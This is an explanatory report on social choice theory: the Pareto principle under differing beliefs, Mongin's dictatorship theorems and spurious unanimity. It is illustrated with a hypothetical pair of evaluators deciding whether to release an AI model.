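# The Pareto Principle When Beliefs Differ, and How to Combine Conflicting AI Evaluations and Forecasts

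## Beliefs, values and the demand to respect unanimity

The Pareto principle is a rule for collective choice under which a group should prefer one option to another if every member does. It is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto and is unrelated to the "80/20 rule", which is also called the Pareto principle. Economists use it to judge markets and policies, and Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, describes it as a fundamental requirement of that work. The principle seems hard to object to, since there appears to be nothing left to settle when everyone agrees.

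When options have uncertain results, people can disagree about how likely each result is and how good or bad it would be, yet still prefer the same option. As Nakamura recounts, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in the 1990s, proved that a group that respects every such agreement, and also reasons from one set of probabilities and one set of values, ends up copying a single member. This problem matters to anyone who must act on several other people's judgements, such as a minister with a panel of scientists or a regulator with conflicting safety evaluations of an AI system. In this report, the parties are the people or bodies whose judgements need combining, and the observer is whoever combines them.

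### Two evaluators and one release

Suppose two evaluators must choose between releasing an AI model and holding it back. This example is hypothetical and uses figures chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Decision theorists describe such a choice in terms of states, acts, utilities and probabilities. A state is one way the world may turn out. Here, the safeguards work in one state and fail in the other. An act is an option whose result depends on the state, and the two acts here are to release or to hold. A utility is a number for how good an evaluator considers a result to be. Each evaluator also assigns a probability to every state. These probabilities are subjective, meaning that they express the evaluator's own degree of belief, because there is no known mechanism, like a roulette wheel, or long record that establishes the chance that the safeguards fail.

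Both evaluators score holding back at 0 in either state, and a release that goes well at 1. Evaluator 1 thinks failure unlikely but very harmful, with a probability of 0.1 and a utility of −5. Evaluator 2 thinks failure more likely than not but fairly mild, with a probability of 0.6 and a utility of −0.5. The expected utility of an act is the sum of its utilities in each state, each multiplied by the probability of that state. For release this gives:

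- Evaluator 1: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4
- Evaluator 2: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.1

Holding back has an expected utility of 0 for both, so both prefer release.

The −5 reflects how Evaluator 1 trades off the possible outcomes, not an amount of harm in any physical unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain how to derive such numbers from the odds at which someone is indifferent between a middling result for certain and a gamble between a better and a worse one. Evaluator 1 is indifferent when the probability of failure is 1/6, and Evaluator 2 when it is 2/3. These are the highest risks they would tolerate, and each believes the actual risk is a little lower. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so doubling all of one evaluator's utilities, or adding 10 to each, would not change that evaluator's preferences.

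A theorem published by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954 justifies assigning people such numbers. He showed that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy seven axioms ranks those acts as if by expected utility. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that these preferences determine the person's probabilities completely, and their utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. Real evaluators will not fully satisfy the axioms, but the two in the example do, so what follows does not depend on anyone reasoning badly.

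### What the Pareto principle requires

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the principle. Under the weak version, if every party strictly prefers one act to another, the observer must too. Under the strong version, if every party is indifferent between two acts, the observer must be indifferent, and if at least one party strictly prefers the first act and none strictly prefers the second, the observer must strictly prefer the first.

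In the release example, the weak and strong versions give the same answer because both evaluators strictly prefer release. If Evaluator 2 raised its probability of failure from 0.6 to 2/3, it would become indifferent. The weak version would then not apply, but the strong version would still require the observer to prefer release, as Evaluator 1 does.

Economists distinguish preferences *ex ante*, before anyone knows the state, from preferences *ex post*, once the state is known. The two evaluators also agree ex post, since both will be glad of a release if the safeguards work and will regret it if they fail. But that agreement doesn't help an observer who has to decide today, before knowing whether the safeguards work. Only the ex ante Pareto principle gives an answer about the release itself, and that principle causes the difficulty.

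The principle also concerns preferences, which can differ from votes and recommendations. Mongin points out that a candidate can win unanimously even if some voters preferred someone else and voted tactically. Similarly, an evaluator might recommend release only to keep a client, and that recommendation would carry no weight under the Pareto principle.

The principle appeals partly to a kind of individualism, in which the observer is supposed to serve the parties and not some separate interest of the state or the institution. In many versions of the problem, the observer also has no independent opinion on the facts. The only grounds for opposing a unanimous preference are then the parties' own probabilities and utilities, but these can still create problems for the principle.

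### Raiffa's observation

An observer who wants a single assessment of the release might average the two probabilities and the two utilities. The average probability of failure is 0.35 and the average utility of failure is −2.75. The expected utility of release is then 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × (−2.75), or about −0.31, which is worse than holding back.

| | Probability of failure | Utility of failure | Expected utility of release | Better act |
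|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 0.1 | −5 | 0.4 | Release |
| Evaluator 2 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 | Release |
| Averages | 0.35 | −2.75 | −0.31 | Hold |

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) reports a case from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's 1968 book *Decision Analysis*. A decision maker consults several experts, each of whom supplies both probabilities and utilities. Every expert may prefer option *a* to option *b*, even though *b* has the higher expected utility when it is calculated from their average probabilities and average utilities. Raiffa thought the averages were the better guide, which means giving up the Pareto principle in such cases.

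In *Agents in Discord*, Metschl works through a version with two people, Alice and Bob, and two options, *x* and *y*. Alice puts the expected utilities at 4.4 for *x* and 5.0 for *y*, and Bob puts them at 4.1 and 6.9, so both prefer *y*. But when their probabilities and utilities are averaged, *x* scores 6 and *y* scores 4.45, which reverses their shared preference by a clear margin.

The reversal occurs because multiplying an average probability by an average utility mixes each evaluator's beliefs with the other's values. The result, −0.31, is the mean of four expected utilities. Two are the evaluators' own, 0.4 and 0.1. The third, 0.85, combines Evaluator 1's low probability of failure with Evaluator 2's mild view of the harm. The fourth, −2.6, combines Evaluator 2's high probability with Evaluator 1's severe view of the harm. It makes the mean negative, although neither evaluator holds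 that combination of views. One can see this as a defect of averaging, since it gives weight to an opinion that nobody has, or as its purpose, since Evaluator 2 may be right about the risk and Evaluator 1 about the harm. Release would then be a very bad idea, and neither evaluator's own calculation covers that possibility.

The averages above assume that a successful release is worth 1 to both evaluators, but nothing in their preferences requires that. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, defends a rule that averages the probabilities but first rescales each party's utilities so that the worst result scores 0 and the best scores 1. On that scale, holding back is worth 0.83 to Evaluator 1 and 0.33 to Evaluator 2, an average of 0.58, while release has an expected utility of 0.65, so the averages now favor release, as both evaluators do.

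The conflict in the release example therefore depends on treating the common scale as meaningful, for instance because both evaluators measure harm against the same benefit. Raiffa's observation holds without that assumption. In one of Brandl's examples, utilities already run from 0 to 1. The first person is indifferent between two acts and the second prefers act *f* to act *g*, so the strong Pareto principle favours *f*, but on the averages *f* scores 0.5 and *g* scores 0.85. If the first person's confidence in the more likely state rises from 90% to 91%, both people strictly prefer *f*, and the averages still favour *g* by a wide margin.

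### Harsanyi's theorem and the assumption of shared probabilities

Raiffa's cases are surprising partly because respect for unanimity and the adding up of utilities had seemed to go together. The economist John Harsanyi had proved as much in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His theorem is about lotteries, which are options whose results come with stated probabilities that are the same for everyone. Suppose that each party ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the observer does so too, and that the observer respects the Pareto principle. Then the observer's utility must be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities:

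W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

Here U₁ to Uₙ are the parties' utilities, a₁ to aₙ are the weights and b is a constant. Harsanyi assumed only the indifference clause of the Pareto principle, which allows negative weights. Mongin and Pivato note that if the other clause of the strong version is added, one can choose weights that are all positive. The theorem does not fix the size of the weights, but Brandl's rule about scales does.

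Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's argument shows where the addition comes from. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both dislike coconuts. In one lottery, a fair coin decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Both lotteries give each person an even chance of the fruit they like, so Ann and Bob are each indifferent between them. By the Pareto principle, the observer must be indifferent too. Since the observer also ranks lotteries by expected utility, the gain from pleasing both must equal the gain from pleasing Ann alone plus the gain from pleasing Bob alone.

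The argument works only if everyone agrees on the probability of heads. If Bob thinks heads has a probability of 0.8, he prefers the lottery in which he gets the strawberry on heads. He is no longer indifferent, so the Pareto principle no longer applies to the comparison and the derivation fails at its first step.

The release example has the same problem. Evaluator 1 sees releasing the model as a lottery with a 10% chance of failure, while Evaluator 2 sees it as a lottery with a 60% chance. With equal weights, Harsanyi's formula gives the observer a utility of −2.75 for failure, but no probability of failure. At that utility, releasing the model is better than holding it back if the probability of failure is below about 27% and worse if it is above, and the evaluators' probabilities fall on opposite sides of this threshold.

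Raiffa's puzzle could not have come up if the evaluators had shared a probability. Suppose both put the probability of failure at 0.35. Evaluator 1's expected utility for release would then be −1.10 and Evaluator 2's would be 0.475. The mean is −0.31, the same figure that the averages gave before. But now the evaluators disagree about whether to release, so there is no unanimous preference for the observer to override.

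An observer could instead average the evaluators' expected utilities, 0.4 and 0.1, and get 0.25 in favour of release. This method never overrides a unanimous preference. But when the evaluators differ in both probabilities and utilities, generally no single pair of a probability of failure and a measure of harm would justify the observer's choices across all acts.

According to Metschl, Harsanyi did not worry about differences in belief because he held that rational people with the same information would arrive at the same probabilities. Any difference in belief would then come from a difference in information, and sharing the information should remove it. Even someone who accepts this view may have to decide before all the information has been shared, and Metschl adds that the information needed is often not available to anyone. Gilboa and colleagues think that much ordinary disagreement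 is about beliefs, since people share the goals of peace and prosperity but differ over what will bring them about.

### Combining choices and combining probabilities

The observer may combine the parties' choices, meaning which act each of them prefers, and the Pareto principle applies to these. Alternatively, the observer may combine their probabilities, and also their utilities if those are wanted. The simplest of several rules for pooling probabilities is averaging, which turns 0.1 and 0.6 into 0.35. *Group Decisions in the Face of Differences of Opinion* describes an executive who consults disinterested experts, and treats resolving their differences about the facts as the essential problem.

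People can agree on a choice without agreeing on the probabilities, and vice versa. In the original example, the evaluators agree on release but disagree about whether failure is more likely than success. When they share a probability of 0.35, they agree on the risk, but one of them wants to hold the model back. Mongin therefore treats unanimity about probabilities as a separate principle, under which the observer should think one event more probable than another if every party does. Someone can accept that principle and reject the Pareto principle for acts, or the reverse. Mongin argues that neither binds the observer in every case.

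An observer can't tell from recommendations alone whether evaluators also agree on probabilities and utilities. Suppose a second pair of evaluators both put the probability of failure at 0.1 and its utility at −0.5. Each would give release an expected utility of 0.85, and they would not disagree about anything in the calculation. An observer who collected only recommendations would still hear the same thing from this pair as from the original pair, because all four evaluators recommend release.

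## Why unanimity forces a dictator when beliefs and values both differ

In the release example, averaging the two evaluators' probabilities and utilities produced an observer who wanted to hold the model back, although both evaluators preferred release. A different compromise keeps the average utility of −2.75 for failure but lowers the probability of failure from 0.35 to 0.25. Release then has an expected utility of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−2.75), or about 0.06, so the observer agrees with both evaluators.

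But the same observer can go wrong on the next decision. Suppose the developer also has a weaker model, which would do just as much harm if the safeguards failed but is worth only 0.8 to both evaluators if they work. The expected utilities of releasing it are:

- Evaluator 1: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.22
- Evaluator 2: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.02
- Observer: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−2.75) = −0.09

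Both evaluators prefer release, but the observer prefers to hold back. The observer could adjust the numbers again, but would then disagree with both evaluators about some other choice. Several theorems published between 1979 and 1998 show that the observer can avoid this only by copying one of the evaluators.

### Pooling beliefs and values separately

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, studied procedures that combine the members' probabilities and utilities into a group's. They assumed that the group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its utilities only on the members' utilities. If all members have the same probabilities, the group must adopt them. The group then maximises expected utility, and its choice must be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other available act is preferred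 by some members and liked less by none. They proved that a procedure can meet all these conditions only if it takes the group's probabilities from a single member.

Averaging the probabilities and averaging the utilities, as in Raiffa's cases, is a procedure of this kind. Keeping the two separate lets a panel settle the facts without regard to what anyone wants, but it also rules out a possible solution. The observer who moved from 0.35 to 0.25 did so to reach the answer both evaluators wanted, so the probability depended on the utilities. Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem doesn't cover an observer who is willing to do that.

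### Mongin's theorems

*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1995) drops the assumption of separate pooling. For one fixed set of parties, it requires only that the observer's ranking of acts maximise expected utility for some probabilities and some utilities, and respect the parties' unanimous preferences. If the parties' views are diverse enough, the only such rankings under the weaker forms of the Pareto principle are dictatorial, and under the strong form there are none.

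The 1995 theorem uses Savage's framework, in which no event comes with a known chance. Mongin later proved the same conclusions more simply in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, using a framework devised by Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann. There, the result of an act in each state can be a lottery with known odds, such as a roulette spin. All parties accept these odds, even if they disagree about how likely the states are.

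The observer in Mongin's main example is a person, so the objection that a group need not reason like a single person doesn't apply there. An insurer is thinking of selling a new kind of policy and asks a panel of experts to rank the possible versions. The insurer doesn't know how to elicit the experts' probabilities, so can use only their preferences. Mongin finds it natural to hold the insurer to the same standards of reasoning as the experts.

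For two parties, the theorem needs only two assumptions about how they differ. Their probabilities must not be the same, and neither party's utilities may be a rescaling of the other's. A rescaling here can change the zero and the unit, and can also turn the whole scale upside down. What the observer can do then depends on the form of the Pareto principle:

- Under the weak Pareto principle, the observer must have exactly the probabilities and utilities of one of the two parties. Mongin calls that party a dictator.
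- If the observer only has to be indifferent whenever both parties are, one further possibility appears, which is to take one party's probabilities and reverse that party's utilities.
- Under the strong Pareto principle, no expected-utility ranking is possible, not even a copy of one party's.

A party is a dictator here if the observer's ranking of acts matches that party's. The party need not have any power or even know about the decision. Because the theorem concerns one fixed set of views, the observer could match a different party if those views changed.

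Copying one evaluator fails under the strong principle when that evaluator is indifferent between two options and the other is not. Evaluator 1 is indifferent between holding back and a gamble with a one-in-six chance of failure. Evaluator 2 prefers the gamble, so the observer must prefer it too, but an exact copy of Evaluator 1 would be indifferent.

The statisticians and philosophers Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish had published a parallel result for two people in 1989, also in Anscombe and Aumann's framework. They looked for a compromise between two expected-utility maximisers that would respect every preference the two share and also maximise expected utility. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), they found that the conditions for such a compromise remain very restrictive even if the value of a result can vary with the state.

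### The proof for two parties

The proof below follows Mongin's for the Anscombe–Aumann framework. In it, p₁(s) is the probability that Party 1 gives to state s, u₁(r) is Party 1's utility for result r, and U₁ is Party 1's expected utility for an act. The subscript 2 denotes the same quantities for Party 2, and the subscript 0 denotes them for the observer.

1. **The observer's score is a weighted sum.** Harsanyi's theorem needs lotteries whose odds everyone accepts. The parties disagree about the states but agree about the roulette wheel, so the theorem applies to lotteries whose prizes are whole acts. It follows that U₀ = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + b, for some weights a₁ and a₂ and some constant b. The weights cannot be negative under the weak Pareto principle, and must both be positive under the strong one.

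2. **The sum must hold in each state.** Choose one result, such as holding back, and let everyone score it at 0, which removes b. Now take an act that gives result r in state s and the zero result in every other state. Its expected utility for Party 1 is p₁(s)u₁(r), and likewise for the others. Therefore p₀(s)u₀(r) = a₁p₁(s)u₁(r) + a₂p₂(s)u₂(r).

3. **Add up the states.** Each person's probabilities sum to 1, so adding this equation over all states gives u₀(r) = a₁u₁(r) + a₂u₂(r).

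4. **Combine the two equations.** Multiply the equation in step 3 by p₀(s) and subtract the one in step 2. This leaves a₁[p₀(s) − p₁(s)]u₁(r) + a₂[p₀(s) − p₂(s)]u₂(r) = 0, for every state and every result.

5. **Use the difference in utilities.** If the number multiplying u₁(r) or u₂(r) were not zero, one party's utilities would be a multiple of the other's, or the same for every result. The assumptions exclude both. So a₁[p₀(s) − p₁(s)] = 0 and a₂[p₀(s) − p₂(s)] = 0 in every state. The observer must share Party 1's probabilities unless a₁ is zero, and Party 2's unless a₂ is zero.

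6. **Use the difference in probabilities.** If neither weight were zero, the observer would share both parties' probabilities, which is impossible because they differ. If both weights were zero, the observer would be indifferent between all acts, which the framework rules out. Exactly one weight is therefore non-zero, and the observer has that party's probabilities and, by step 3, that party's utilities. The strong Pareto principle requires two positive weights, so no observer can satisfy it.

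Step 2 uses the assumption that the observer maximises expected utility. The left side of that equation is one probability multiplied by one utility, but the right side is a sum of two such products, which usually can't be rewritten as a single product.

Savage's framework has no roulette wheel for step 1, but it lets us divide events as finely as we like. Gilboa and colleagues use a theorem of Aleksei Lyapunov to show that we can therefore always divide the states into events whose probabilities all parties agree on, even if they disagree about the probabilities of other events. These agreed events can replace the wheel.

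In a 1993 working paper with the same title as the 1995 article, Mongin describes the observer's problem as "overdetermined". The observer's utilities must be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, and the observer's probabilities must be a weighted sum of their probabilities, but the Pareto principle supplies only one set of weights for both sums.

### The proof applied to the release example

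Let p₀ be the observer's probability that the safeguards fail. The equation in step 2 must hold for every result that could follow a failure. One such result is the harm. Another is a benefit as large as that of a successful release, which might come from a bet on the failure. With the evaluators' own numbers, and with the minus signs removed from the line for harm, this gives:

- Benefit: p₀ × (a₁ + a₂) = 0.1a₁ + 0.6a₂
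- Harm: p₀ × (5a₁ + 0.5a₂) = 0.5a₁ + 0.3a₂

An observer who averages the evaluators' expected utilities gives them equal weights. With equal weights, p₀, the observer's probability of failure, has to be 0.35 when a benefit depends on failure and about 0.15 when the harm does. The figure for harm is lower because Evaluator 1 thinks failure is unlikely and considers the harm ten times as bad as Evaluator 2 does, so Evaluator 1's probability counts for much more in the harm equation.

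The conflict remains unless one of the weights is zero, because solving each equation for p₀ and setting the two answers equal gives 2.25 × a₁ × a₂ = 0. If a₂ is zero, the observer has Evaluator 1's probability of 0.1 and utility of −5. If a₁ is zero, the observer has Evaluator 2's probability of 0.6 and utility of −0.5.

The number 2.25 is the gap between the evaluators' probabilities, 0.5, multiplied by the gap between their utilities for failure, 4.5. If either gap were zero, the product would be zero and any weights would work. The impossibility therefore arises only when the evaluators disagree about both probabilities and utilities.

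*Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* reports that Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi traced the conflict in Savage's framework to two of his axioms. The first requires that a person rank results the same way in every state. The second requires that a person who would rather bet on one event than on another keep that preference whatever the prize. The observer who averages expected utilities violates the second axiom, because this observer considers failure more likely than a 20% spin of the wheel when a benefit is at stake and less likely when the harm is at stake.

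### More than two parties

When there are more than two parties, the observer may take probabilities from one and utilities from another. Mongin therefore distinguishes three kinds of dictator. A probability dictator is a party whose probabilities the observer shares. A utility dictator is a party whose utilities the observer shares, though the zero point and unit of the scale may differ, and an overall dictator is both.

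Beyond differing, the parties must now also have affinely independent utilities, which means that no party's utilities can be written as a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. An equivalent condition on preferences, which Nakamura calls Preference Diversity, is that for each party there are two results such that this party prefers one to the other and everyone else is indifferent between them.

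The two evaluators satisfy this condition. Only Evaluator 2 has a preference between holding back and the gamble with a one in six chance of failure. Only Evaluator 1 has a preference between holding back and a gamble with a two in three chance of failure, and it prefers to hold back.

Pairs like these let us set up bets that matter to only one evaluator, which gives a more intuitive argument for the impossibility under the strong Pareto principle. Suppose that winning a bet means holding the model back, and losing means facing the gamble with a two in three chance of failure. Evaluator 1 would rather bet on a 20% spin of the wheel than on the safeguards failing, which it considers only 10% likely. Evaluator 2 is indifferent between the two bets, so the strong Pareto principle requires the observer to side with Evaluator 1 and therefore to consider failure less than 20% likely.

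Now suppose the winner gets the gamble with a one in six chance of failure and the loser has to hold back. Only Evaluator 2 cares about this bet, and it would rather win if the safeguards fail, which it considers 60% likely, than win on a spin with a 20% chance. The observer must share this preference, and so must consider safeguard failure more than 20% likely. The observer cannot hold both views. In effect, the strong principle makes each evaluator the sole authority on the probabilities in any bet that only that evaluator cares about.

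Mongin points out that affine independence, which is meant to express diversity, also guarantees some agreement. If we mix the preferred results from all the pairs in equal shares, and mix the less preferred results in the same way, we get two lotteries that every party ranks in the same order.

The corresponding condition for probabilities is linear independence, under which no party's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others'. This requires at least as many states as parties. Mongin's results for any number of parties are as follows:

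| Condition | Weak Pareto | Strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Independent probabilities | There is a utility dictator | Possible only if all utilities are rescalings of one another |
| Independent utilities | There is a probability dictator | Possible only if all probabilities are the same |
| Both | There is an overall dictator | Impossible |

If neither condition holds, the observer may have more freedom. Suppose a third evaluator gives failure a probability of 0.8 and a utility of −6.5, so that all three differ in both respects. On average, they give failure a probability of 0.5 and a utility of −4. An observer with these averages gives every act an expected utility equal to the mean of the three evaluators', and so respects all their unanimous preferences without copying any of them.

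This works because, across the three evaluators, how likely they think failure is doesn't correlate with how harmful they think it would be. With only two evaluators, these estimates must correlate unless the evaluators agree on either the probability or the harm. The example doesn't require exact figures, since unequal weights can compensate for small changes in the third evaluator's estimates.

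The example has only three results (a success, a failure and holding back), and three parties' utilities can't be affinely independent unless there are at least four. As the evaluators distinguish more kinds of harm and more states, their views are less likely to be dependent, and dictatorship returns. Mongin concedes that the theorem is less simple for three or more parties, because the independence conditions are technical and harder to interpret than a plain difference of opinion.

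### Where the theorem does not apply

If all parties share the same probabilities, the observer can adopt them and weight the utilities in any way, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If all parties share the same utilities, the observer can adopt those and use any weighted average of the probabilities. The dictatorship result therefore does not apply to evaluators who differ only in their probabilities, however far apart those probabilities are.

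For instance, suppose both evaluators scored failure at −5 but kept their probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6. Each would favour release only if its probability of failure were below one in six. If both probabilities were on the same side of that threshold, any average of them would be too, so an observer who averaged them could never override the evaluators when they agreed about release. Step 2 of the proof extends this to every other act.

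The exception requires the shared utilities to match exactly, but two real evaluators will never weigh every harm identically. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) shows that near agreement is almost as good if one relaxes the Pareto principle slightly. The observer may override a unanimous preference, but only if the unanimously preferred act is worse by no more than a small amount ε on the observer's own scale. If no party's utility for any result differs from Party 1's by more than ε/2, the observer can use Party 1's utilities with any weighted average of the probabilities. This still makes Party 1 a utility dictator but does not require a probability dictator.

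Scores run from −5 to 1. If Evaluator 2 scored failure at −4.9, for example, ε would be 0.2, and an observer who averaged the probabilities would override the evaluators only in close cases. With the original score of −0.5, ε would have to be 9, which is more than the scale's length of 6, so the relaxed principle would rule out nothing.

Exactly opposed utilities are another exception. Suppose Evaluator 2's utilities were the reverse of Evaluator 1's, and the observer gave Evaluator 1 seven times the weight of Evaluator 2. The observer would then have Evaluator 1's utilities and a probability of failure of about 0.02, lower than either evaluator's. This satisfies even the strong Pareto principle, but it is hard to see why an observer should be more confident in the safeguards than both evaluators.

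The proof also assumes that the observer ranks every conceivable act, including one that brings a benefit only if the safeguards fail. A regulator might have far fewer options. Suppose it can only hold back or release models that bring a benefit if the safeguards work and a harm if they fail. An observer with a probability of 0.2 and a utility of −2.75 would then agree with the two evaluators whenever they agreed with each other, including on the weaker model on which the earlier compromise failed.

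But adding one more option can make this compromise fail too. Suppose a developer offers a still weaker model, worth 0.4 if the safeguards work, together with a payment that adds 0.16 to everyone's score either way. Both evaluators give this offer an expected utility of 0.02 and prefer it to holding back, but the observer gives it −0.07 and turns it down.

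## Whether agreement for conflicting reasons should count

Under the impossibility theorem, the observer must either disregard some unanimous preferences or stop ranking acts by one set of probabilities and one set of utilities. Mongin argued for the first option in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997 but not published until 2016. His argument doesn't rely on the theorem. He holds that when people agree on a choice for conflicting reasons, their agreement gives an observer no reason to make that choice. Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, credit him with coining the term "spurious unanimity" for such agreement.

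### Mongin's argument

In Mongin's main example, a poor country, L, has old traditions of handicraft and simple farming. Its neighbour across the river, T, has modernised fast, harming its own traditions and environment. An international organisation will pay for a bridge between them as soon as the people of L agree to it, so cost is not an issue.

One group in L expects the bridge to bring in so many goods, people and techniques from T that the old way of life, which it considers backward, will disappear. The other group values the old way of life. It expects T's businesses to take little interest in such a small country, and thinks the bridge will only make life a little more convenient. Everyone in L therefore wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks the organisation should not use their agreement as a reason to fund it.

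His argument has three premises:

1. The observer needs reasons for ranking the unanimously preferred option above the other.
2. The fact that people prefer an option is not in itself such a reason.
3. The observer may draw only on the parties' preferences and their reasons for them.

The observer's reasons must therefore come from the parties' reasons. In L, one group wants the bridge because it believes the bridge will end the old way of life, and the other because it believes the bridge won't. To choose between these reasons, the observer would need a further rule, which premise 3 excludes. So the agreement doesn't oblige the observer to favour or oppose the bridge, which might still be a good idea on other grounds.

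Premise 3 expresses the individualism behind the Pareto principle. Premise 2 is more controversial. Mongin defends it partly by arguing that a taste can justify little. Someone who likes books can't claim more public money for libraries just because they like books, and Mongin sees no reason why the claim should become compelling if everyone shares the taste. What people prefer can also differ from what is good for them, as with a smoker who would rather not stop.

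Mongin has in mind reflective people who can all defend their preferences. He objects only that their defences conflict, so his argument does not assume that anyone in L is irrational.

The bridge is a good idea if either group is right about both the facts and the values, but the observer must also consider that the first group may be right about the facts and the second about the values. The bridge would then destroy a way of life worth keeping. Neither group allows for this possibility when it supports the bridge, just as neither evaluator in the release example allowed for a failure that was both likely and very harmful.

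### The duel and the two acts

Gilboa and colleagues give a starker example. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel, but either can still back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which means death. If a man thinks he will win with probability p, his expected utility from the duel is p − 5(1 − p), or 6p − 5, so he prefers to fight only if p is greater than 5/6.

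Both men want to fight, so each must think his own chance of winning is more than 5/6 and the other's is less than 1/6. Whatever the true odds are, at least one of them overestimates his chance by more than 33 percentage points. If they agreed on the odds, at least one would back out.

Mongin's general construction needs only an event E and two results, c and c′. Party 1 thinks E more likely than not and prefers c to c′. Party 2 thinks E less likely than not and prefers c′ to c. Now consider two acts:

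- Act *a* gives c if E happens and c′ if it doesn't.
- Act *b* gives c′ if E happens and c if it doesn't.

Both parties prefer *a*, because each thinks *a* is more likely than *b* to produce the result he or she wants. Suppose Party 1 gives E a probability of 0.6 and Party 2 gives it 0.4, and each assigns a utility of 1 to the result he or she wants and 0 to the other. Both then give *a* an expected utility of 0.6 and *b* 0.4.

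In Mongin and Pivato's example, which uses similar probabilities, a policy gives each party a utility of 20 in the state that party thinks more likely and −10 in the other. Both parties assign the policy an expected utility of 8, compared with 0 for doing nothing. If we average the probabilities and utilities in each case, as Raiffa would, we get different verdicts. Suppose each man in the duel gives himself a 90% chance of winning.

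| | Each party's expected utilities | On the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Duel, against no duel | 0.4 against 0 | −2 against 0 |
| Act *a*, against act *b* | 0.6 against 0.4 | 0.5 against 0.5 |
| Mongin and Pivato's policy, against doing nothing | 8 against 0 | 5 against 0 |

The duel is bad on the averages because, whoever wins, the loser loses far more by dying than the winner gains. The policy is good on the averages because one party gains 20 and the other loses only 10, whichever state occurs. These verdicts assume that the parties' utilities share a common scale, but they illustrate why Mongin doesn't tell the observer to reverse a spurious agreement. The policy's net gain is a good reason to choose it, even though the parties' agreement is a bad one.

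### Why such cases are plentiful

In Savage's framework, any difference in probabilities is enough for the two-act construction, because one can divide events as finely as one likes and recombine the pieces. The parties don't have to disagree as strongly as the construction seems to require, with one thinking E more likely than not and the other thinking the opposite.

Suppose two parties put the probability that a dam fails at 0.1 and 0.3, so both think failure unlikely. They agree that a wheel has a 40% chance of landing on red, whether or not the dam fails. Let E be the event that the dam fails, the wheel lands on red, or both. The first party gives E a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, and the second gives it 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, so they disagree about whether E is more likely than not. If they also rank some pair of results in opposite orders, the construction gives two acts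 on which they agree for opposite reasons.

Mongin shows that there are infinitely many cases of agreement for conflicting reasons whenever two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of results differently. He suspects the same holds in other theories that treat beliefs and desires as independent reasons for acting, but he doesn't prove it. His result covers all conceivable acts, many of them odd bets that nobody would offer, so we can't infer from it how often real panels agree for conflicting reasons.

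### Comparison with the impossibility theorem

According to Mongin, most writers respond to the theorem by giving up the Pareto principle, because they consider maximising expected utility a requirement of rationality. So their case against the principle is only as strong as their case for requiring the observer to maximise expected utility. Someone who doubts that a committee or a state should reason like a single person could keep the principle.

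That response does not work against Mongin's argument about reasons, which applies to any observer who needs reasons, whether or not the observer maximises expected utility. But the argument has no mathematical proof, and someone can avoid its conclusion by denying premise 2. Mongin suggests that some readers will want to use the two arguments together.

They are also connected. Roughly speaking, the theorem's assumptions about diversity guarantee that the Pareto principle will apply to at least one genuine agreement and at least one spurious one, and the proof depends on both. This suggests keeping the principle for genuine agreements only. Gilboa and colleagues see a political benefit in this restriction. If combining everyone's preferences were impossible, a ruling party might feel excused from trying to represent minorities. The theorem provides no such excuse, they argue, because it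 depends on a condition that nobody has to accept.

In Mongin's tentative version of the restricted principle, a unanimous preference binds the observer if and only if the parties agree on both the probability ranking and the utility ranking behind it. In the release example, both evaluators rank a successful release above holding back, and holding back above a failure. But Evaluator 1 thinks success is more likely than failure, and Evaluator 2 thinks the reverse, so the observer is free to reject their shared preference.

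This principle compares rankings, not amounts, so it can miss a large conflict. Suppose Evaluator 2 lowered its probability of failure from 0.6 to 0.45. Both evaluators would then think success more likely than failure, and on a literal reading their agreement would bind the observer. Yet one evaluator would still think failure more than four times as likely as the other does, and the averages would still narrowly favour holding back. The restricted Pareto principle of Gilboa and colleagues is stricter because it applies only when the parties assign the same probabilities.

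Mongin eventually rejects his tentative principle for a different reason. The principle implies that the observer must accept any comparison of probabilities that all parties agree on, and he thinks this is a mistake when each party has private evidence.

His argument also applies when there is no uncertainty. In a second version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" want the old way of life to end but regret that the poor will be more comfortable, because they fear that better-off people will demand more say in politics. The "sentimentalists" want the poor to be more comfortable but regret the loss of the old way of life. Each group thinks the effect it wants outweighs the other, so both support the bridge. Mongin thinks the observer should not endorse this shared preference either.

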